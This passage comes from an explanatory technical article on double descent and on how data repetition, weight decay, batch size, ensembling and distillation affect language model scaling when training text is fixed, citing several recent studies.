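Soon after Nakkiran and colleagues published their results, some AI-safety researchers reasoned that any improvement past the threshold must come from inductive bias, the tendency of training to favor some perfect fits over others. Double descent suggested that inductive bias remains important in large models, although it had seemed possible that it would matter less as models and datasets grew. This interested the researchers because the same bias would help determine what a powerful AI system learns to do.

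Critics argued that the peak appears only when people train networks for far longer than necessary, and that with early stopping, performance always improves as models and datasets grow. Some added that the most powerful systems would have too much data to fit perfectly, so they would never get past the interpolation threshold.

Early stopping generally removes the peak, but a peak remained in the early-stopped ResNet18s on CIFAR-100, in Vigl and Heinrich's sixteen-layer networks and in the October jet study.

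Early stopping weakens the argument from double descent, because a network at its best point has often not fitted all its training labels. But we don't need double descent to see that inductive bias matters. Kubo and colleagues' largest network could fit both correct and wrong labels, but it learned the correct ones first, which is why early stopping works.

Some of the same researchers made the stronger claim that larger networks have a better inductive bias. The physics results on this are mixed. Vigl and Heinrich's largest networks clearly did best on 150,000 collisions, even with early stopping. But in Vigl and colleagues' experiments, size made almost no difference once a network was large enough to overfit.

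Jeffares and van der Schaar call double descent an "edge case", a surprising effect that rarely shows up in practical applications. They see little value in explaining it for its own sake, but think it is useful for testing broader theories of deep learning. They say it prompted methods for setting different learning rates in different layers, a new measure of model complexity and a fresh look at the role of memorisation. Stephenson and Lee's last-layer replacement also came from studying the peak, and it lowered test error when labels were noisy.

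The jet studies mostly support their view of its practical importance. The effect was about a per cent in the ATLAS study, and there was no sign of it with fresh data. It could still mislead someone deciding whether to use more compute. When a few per cent of labels are wrong, ending a run at the first rise in validation error can produce a worse network than continuing would. If the October formula is right, a physicist with a fixed set of jets could increase compute several times over, see almost no gain and give up just before larger networks begin to help.

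## Are larger language models still better when the data are fixed?

In the physics studies, no peak appeared when networks trained on each jet only once. Developers usually train large language models similarly, with one pass through most of the text. A widely used rule from 2022, known as Chinchilla, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter.

At 20 training tokens per parameter, a model has far too little capacity to memorise its training text. Researchers measure a language model's test error as log loss per token, using natural logarithms. A loss of 2.0 means that the model fails to predict about 2.9 bits of each token, or about 58 bits for every 20 tokens. Morris and colleagues estimate that a parameter can hold about 3.6 bits. Many developers now use far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which keeps their models even further from the interpolation threshold.

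Repeating a small body of text can make the threshold relevant again. Suppose a model with 1.4 billion parameters trains repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. It has seven parameters per token, which together can hold about 25 bits. If each token contains 5 unpredictable bits, the model has about five times the capacity it needs to memorise the text. By the same rough count, the threshold for this text is near 280 million parameters.

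Developers may soon have to reuse more of their training text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation spent on pre-training (the first, general stage of training) quadruples each year.

### Repeating a small part of the text

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiment, 90% of the tokens were fresh and the other 10% came from a small sample that they repeated. The sample could be 1% of the total repeated 10 times, or 0.01% repeated 1,000 times.

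Test loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when about 0.1% of the data was repeated 100 times, performing nearly as badly as a model with 340 million parameters.

Measuring the damage as a cut in model size also shows how it changed as models grew. With 1,220 repeats, models of 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models 0.55 times their size. A model with a billion parameters performed like one 0.8 times its size, so the damage was smaller, much as it is past a model-wise peak. With 122 repeats, the damage was centred on models of about a billion parameters. When the repeated share was 90%, test loss fell, rose and fell again during training. At 50%, it reached a long plateau instead of rising.

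Hernandez and colleagues explain the damage from repeated data with rough arithmetic. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0, and a 400-million-parameter model about 2.2. Text that a model has fully memorised has a loss of zero. If memorising the repeated tenth of the data halves the larger model's effective size, its average training loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98. Memorising therefore lowers training loss slightly, even though test loss gets worse. They suspect that the damage peaks when the repeated sample is small enough to memorise but large enough to take up much of the model's capacity.

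Repetition harmed some abilities more than the average loss suggests. When 3% of tokens were repeated at the most damaging rate, test loss rose no more than it would have if the model were 1.15 times smaller. But on a test of copying a paragraph that had already appeared several times, some models did as badly as models a third of their size.

### How the worst case changes with model size

Because every model in the 2022 study had the same 100 billion tokens, the small ones had far more text per parameter than the large ones. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) instead trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on between 5 and 80 tokens per parameter. A tenth of the training tokens again came from repeated documents. Loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats, where it was 1.0% to 4.2% above the loss without repetition.

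Performance was worst at about 1,400 repeats for the smallest model and 155 for the largest, which was ten times the size. At those points, the pool of distinct text being repeated held about 50,000 tokens for the smallest model and 4.5 million for the largest, a ninetyfold difference. In the fitted formulas, the worst pool size is proportional to model size to the power 1.84, and the worst number of repeats is inversely proportional to model size to the power 0.96.

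These are largely the same finding, because the pool is the number of repeated tokens divided by the number of repeats. In Chudnovsky and colleagues' fit, the worst pool grows as compute to the power 0.93, which is slightly slower than compute, although they describe it as growing faster. The trend also can't continue indefinitely, because at about 60 billion parameters the formula puts the worst number of repeats at one, which means no repetition.

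The pool sizes cast doubt on the idea that memorising uses up much of a model's capacity. At the largest model's loss, 4.5 million tokens contain about 20 million unpredictable bits, which is under 2% of the roughly 1.2 billion bits that 344 million parameters could hold at an estimated 3.6 bits each. The share is about a tenth for the 800-million-parameter model in the 2022 study. The real shares may be higher, because the 3.6-bit estimate comes from models that had nothing else to learn.

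Chudnovsky and colleagues measured the wasted compute by calculating how much a run without repetition would need to reach the same loss. At the worst repeat count and 20 tokens per parameter, this was 81% of the compute used for the smallest model and 67% for the largest. If the repeated tenth had only been useless, the figure would be roughly 90%, so repetition did harm. The exact percentages are uncertain because they depend on a curve fitted to six runs, and each setting had only one run. The models also had very light weight decay, 0.01, and nobody has tested whether a stronger setting would remove this peak.

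Linear regression can produce a similar peak. In Chudnovsky and colleagues' version, the only noise comes from features missing from the model. Copies of an example share the same noise, so extra copies don't average it out. If *B* is the signal in the missing features, the expected test error above *B* is

*B* tr[(*C*ᵤ + *rC*_d)⁻¹(*C*ᵤ + *r*²*C*_d)(*C*ᵤ + *rC*_d)⁻¹].

Here *r* is the number of copies and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. *C*ᵤ is the feature matrix of the unrepeated examples multiplied by its transpose, and *C*_d is the same product for one copy of the repeated examples. Including *r* copies of an example multiplies its weight in the fit by *r* but the variance from its noise by *r*².

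The table gives approximate results for 100 features and 10,000 rows of data, a tenth of them repeated, with *B* = 1. The last column is the number of distinct examples that would give the same error.

| Copies of each repeated example | Distinct repeated examples | Extra test error | Equivalent distinct examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.010 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.018 | 5,700 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.037 | 2,800 |
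| 1,000 | 1 | 0.019 | 5,200 |

In the worst case, repeating a tenth of the data leaves 28% of the sample's value. At 100 copies, each repeated example affects the fit in its own direction about as much as the 9,000 other examples combined. More copies strengthen this effect, but fewer examples are then repeated, and each can distort the fit in only one direction.

The analogy explains the shape of the curve better than its position. In this example, the worst number of copies is roughly the number of unrepeated examples divided by the number of features, so it stays the same if both grow in proportion. In the language models, the worst number of repeats fell even though the text grew in proportion to model size.

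### A fixed text and unlimited compute

Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, repeating all of it, and asked how low test loss could go with unlimited compute.

With the usual weight decay of 0.1, both obvious ways to use more compute eventually made the loss worse. Training a model with 300 million parameters for too many epochs raised its loss. Making the model ten times as large improved the loss by less than 0.1, and the loss had begun to rise again by 1.4 billion parameters. That was the largest size tried, so the experiment doesn't show whether a second descent would follow.

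They then tuned weight decay as well. The table shows the settings they chose.

| Parameters | Epochs at the usual weight decay | Epochs after tuning | Tuned weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 8 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 8 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 4 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 4 | 8 | 3.2 |

Loss now fell with every increase in size, as the theory of ridge regression predicts for a well-chosen penalty. The loss closely followed the curve 3.43 + 0.05/*N*^1.02, where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. If the curve holds, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 3.43.

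Tuning lowered the loss more than enlarging the model would. The best loss with the usual weight decay was about 3.75, and the tuned model with 300 million parameters reached 3.57. Enlarging that model without limit would lower its loss by another 0.14.

### Several models, then one small one

Kim and colleagues made better use of the extra parameters by averaging the predictions of separately trained models. Three models of 300 million parameters each, 900 million in total, together achieved a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. As more models were added, the loss approached 3.34. Slightly overfitted models worked better in a group than models trained with the settings that were best for a single model, which is probably how a group of eight reached 3.32.

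Increasing both the size of the models and the number in the group gave an estimated limit of 3.17. To express this in terms of data, Kim and colleagues measured how the standard recipe improved with up to 1.6 billion tokens. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the limit. It would need 3.75 times as much to match the best group they trained, which had five models of 1.4 billion parameters, and 2.09 times as much to match a single tuned model of that size.

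The best group also outperformed the best model with the usual weight decay on three question-answering benchmarks, by about 9% on average. Kim and colleagues report a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency in a separate experiment, where they continued training on mathematical text.

Running a group of eight models takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". They trained a new model with 300 million parameters on the original 200 million tokens mixed with text generated by the group. The student reached a loss of 3.36 and kept 83% of the group's advantage over a single tuned model, at an eighth of the group's size.

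| Model or group | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Best size with the usual weight decay | 3.75 |
| One tuned model, 300 million parameters | 3.57 |
| One tuned model, estimated limit of size | 3.43 |
| Student with 300 million parameters | 3.36 |
| Eight models of 300 million parameters | 3.32 |

The student's result is good evidence that training, rather than capacity, limited the single model. Both models have 300 million parameters, so the architecture could represent a predictor with a loss of 3.36, but ordinary training on the original text did not find one. In another experiment, a student taught by a single model of its own size roughly matched the estimated limit of 3.43, with no larger model used at any stage.

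However, the student had plenty of capacity for such a small body of text, with 1.5 parameters per original token, 30 times the Chinchilla ratio. A student with 20 or more tokens per parameter might not have room for what a group of larger models has learned, and Kim and colleagues didn't test this in their distillation experiments. The limits of 3.43 and 3.17 are also extrapolations. The limits for single models varied by at most 0.02 across three seeds, but this consistency doesn't establish that the curves hold for much larger models.

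### Does size still help with other training recipes?

Later studies suggest that larger models are usually still better when the data are fixed, but how much better depends heavily on the training recipe. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tuned strong weight decay for models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters. On 100 million tokens, tuning lowered the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42. Making the tuned model more than five times as large lowered the loss by only about another 0.07.

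They also re-examined a claim that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in randomly hidden tokens, make better use of scarce text than ordinary models. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a lower loss than the ordinary model, 3.60 compared with 3.88. With strong weight decay, their losses were comparable, at 3.48 for the diffusion model and 3.42 for the ordinary model. Most of the reported advantage therefore came from poor tuning of the ordinary model.

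Hiding tokens still helped somewhat. When Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on partly masked text as well as the original, the loss fell by about 0.006 for the smallest model and 0.03 for the largest. They estimate that training on about 1.3 times as much text would give the same improvement. New text also helped larger models more than smaller ones.

Batch size can have as much influence as weight decay. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained models of three sizes on a billion tokens and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs for each batch size. The table shows the best test losses.

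| Parameters | 512 sequences per batch | 64 sequences per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 153 million | 3.416 | 3.332 |
| 474 million | 3.136 | 3.093 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.124 | 2.977 |

The largest model clearly beats the second largest when batches are small, but the two are almost tied when batches are large. Min thinks the randomness of small batches acts as regularisation, and found that strong weight decay mattered less near the best batch size. It also helped to combine documents into new sequences at every epoch, and to share one table of token representations between the model's input and output and apply weight decay to it. Together, these two changes lowered the largest model's loss to 2.946, even though sharing the table removed about 200 million parameters.

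Lack of training does not explain the smallest model's higher loss in these results. Its best small-batch run lasted 112 epochs, compared with 20 for the largest model, and used more than half as much computation, yet its loss was 0.36 higher. Min did not try distillation, so a lack of capacity may not explain the gap either.

Without weight decay, a fixed text seems to put a ceiling on useful size. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated text with the same amount of fresh text. In their main experiments, which used models of up to 361 million parameters, the extra loss from repetition was

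0.0203 × ((*R* − 1)*N*/*U*)^1.07

bits per byte of text, where *R* is the number of epochs, *N* the number of parameters and *U* the number of distinct tokens. Four epochs with five distinct tokens per parameter cost only about 0.01, which fits an earlier finding that a few repeats are nearly as good as fresh text. But the cost grows with model size if the text stays the same. In separate runs on a billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

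In Chai and Xiong's fitted curves, loss on 500 million tokens of training data is lowest with 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Kim and colleagues' models kept improving up to 1.4 billion parameters on less than half as much text. The size at which larger models stop doing better therefore depends on the training recipe, as Chai and Xiong point out. Their estimate also covers only models with at least five training tokens per parameter, counting repeats.

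Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, also left out weight decay but took each model's result from its best point in training. On 100 million tokens, larger models generally did better up to 680 million parameters, though the gain was small. Their fit implies that increasing the parameters tenfold removes about 5% of the avoidable loss, while increasing the text tenfold removes about 32%.

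They also compared groups of four models with single models of the same total size and training compute. The groups did better by 0.12 to 0.20, so Kim and colleagues' result does not depend on strong weight decay or unlimited compute. Yang and colleagues' theory connects the groups' advantage to the interpolation threshold. In a random-feature model with as many parameters as examples and no label noise, expected test loss eventually grows with training time. This growth comes from differences between models with different random features, and averaging the models reduces it.

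Almost all of these results come from dense models, which use every parameter for every token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated text than dense models do.

The experiments are also small by industry standards. No model has more than about 2 billion parameters, and Kim and colleagues tested at most 1.6 billion distinct tokens. Min extrapolated to a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens and estimated that the best recipe would take about 214 epochs and more than 22 years on 6,144 processors, though Min offers these figures only as an illustration. A developer with a deadline would have to use larger batches, and larger batches nearly erased the 1.5-billion-parameter model's advantage.
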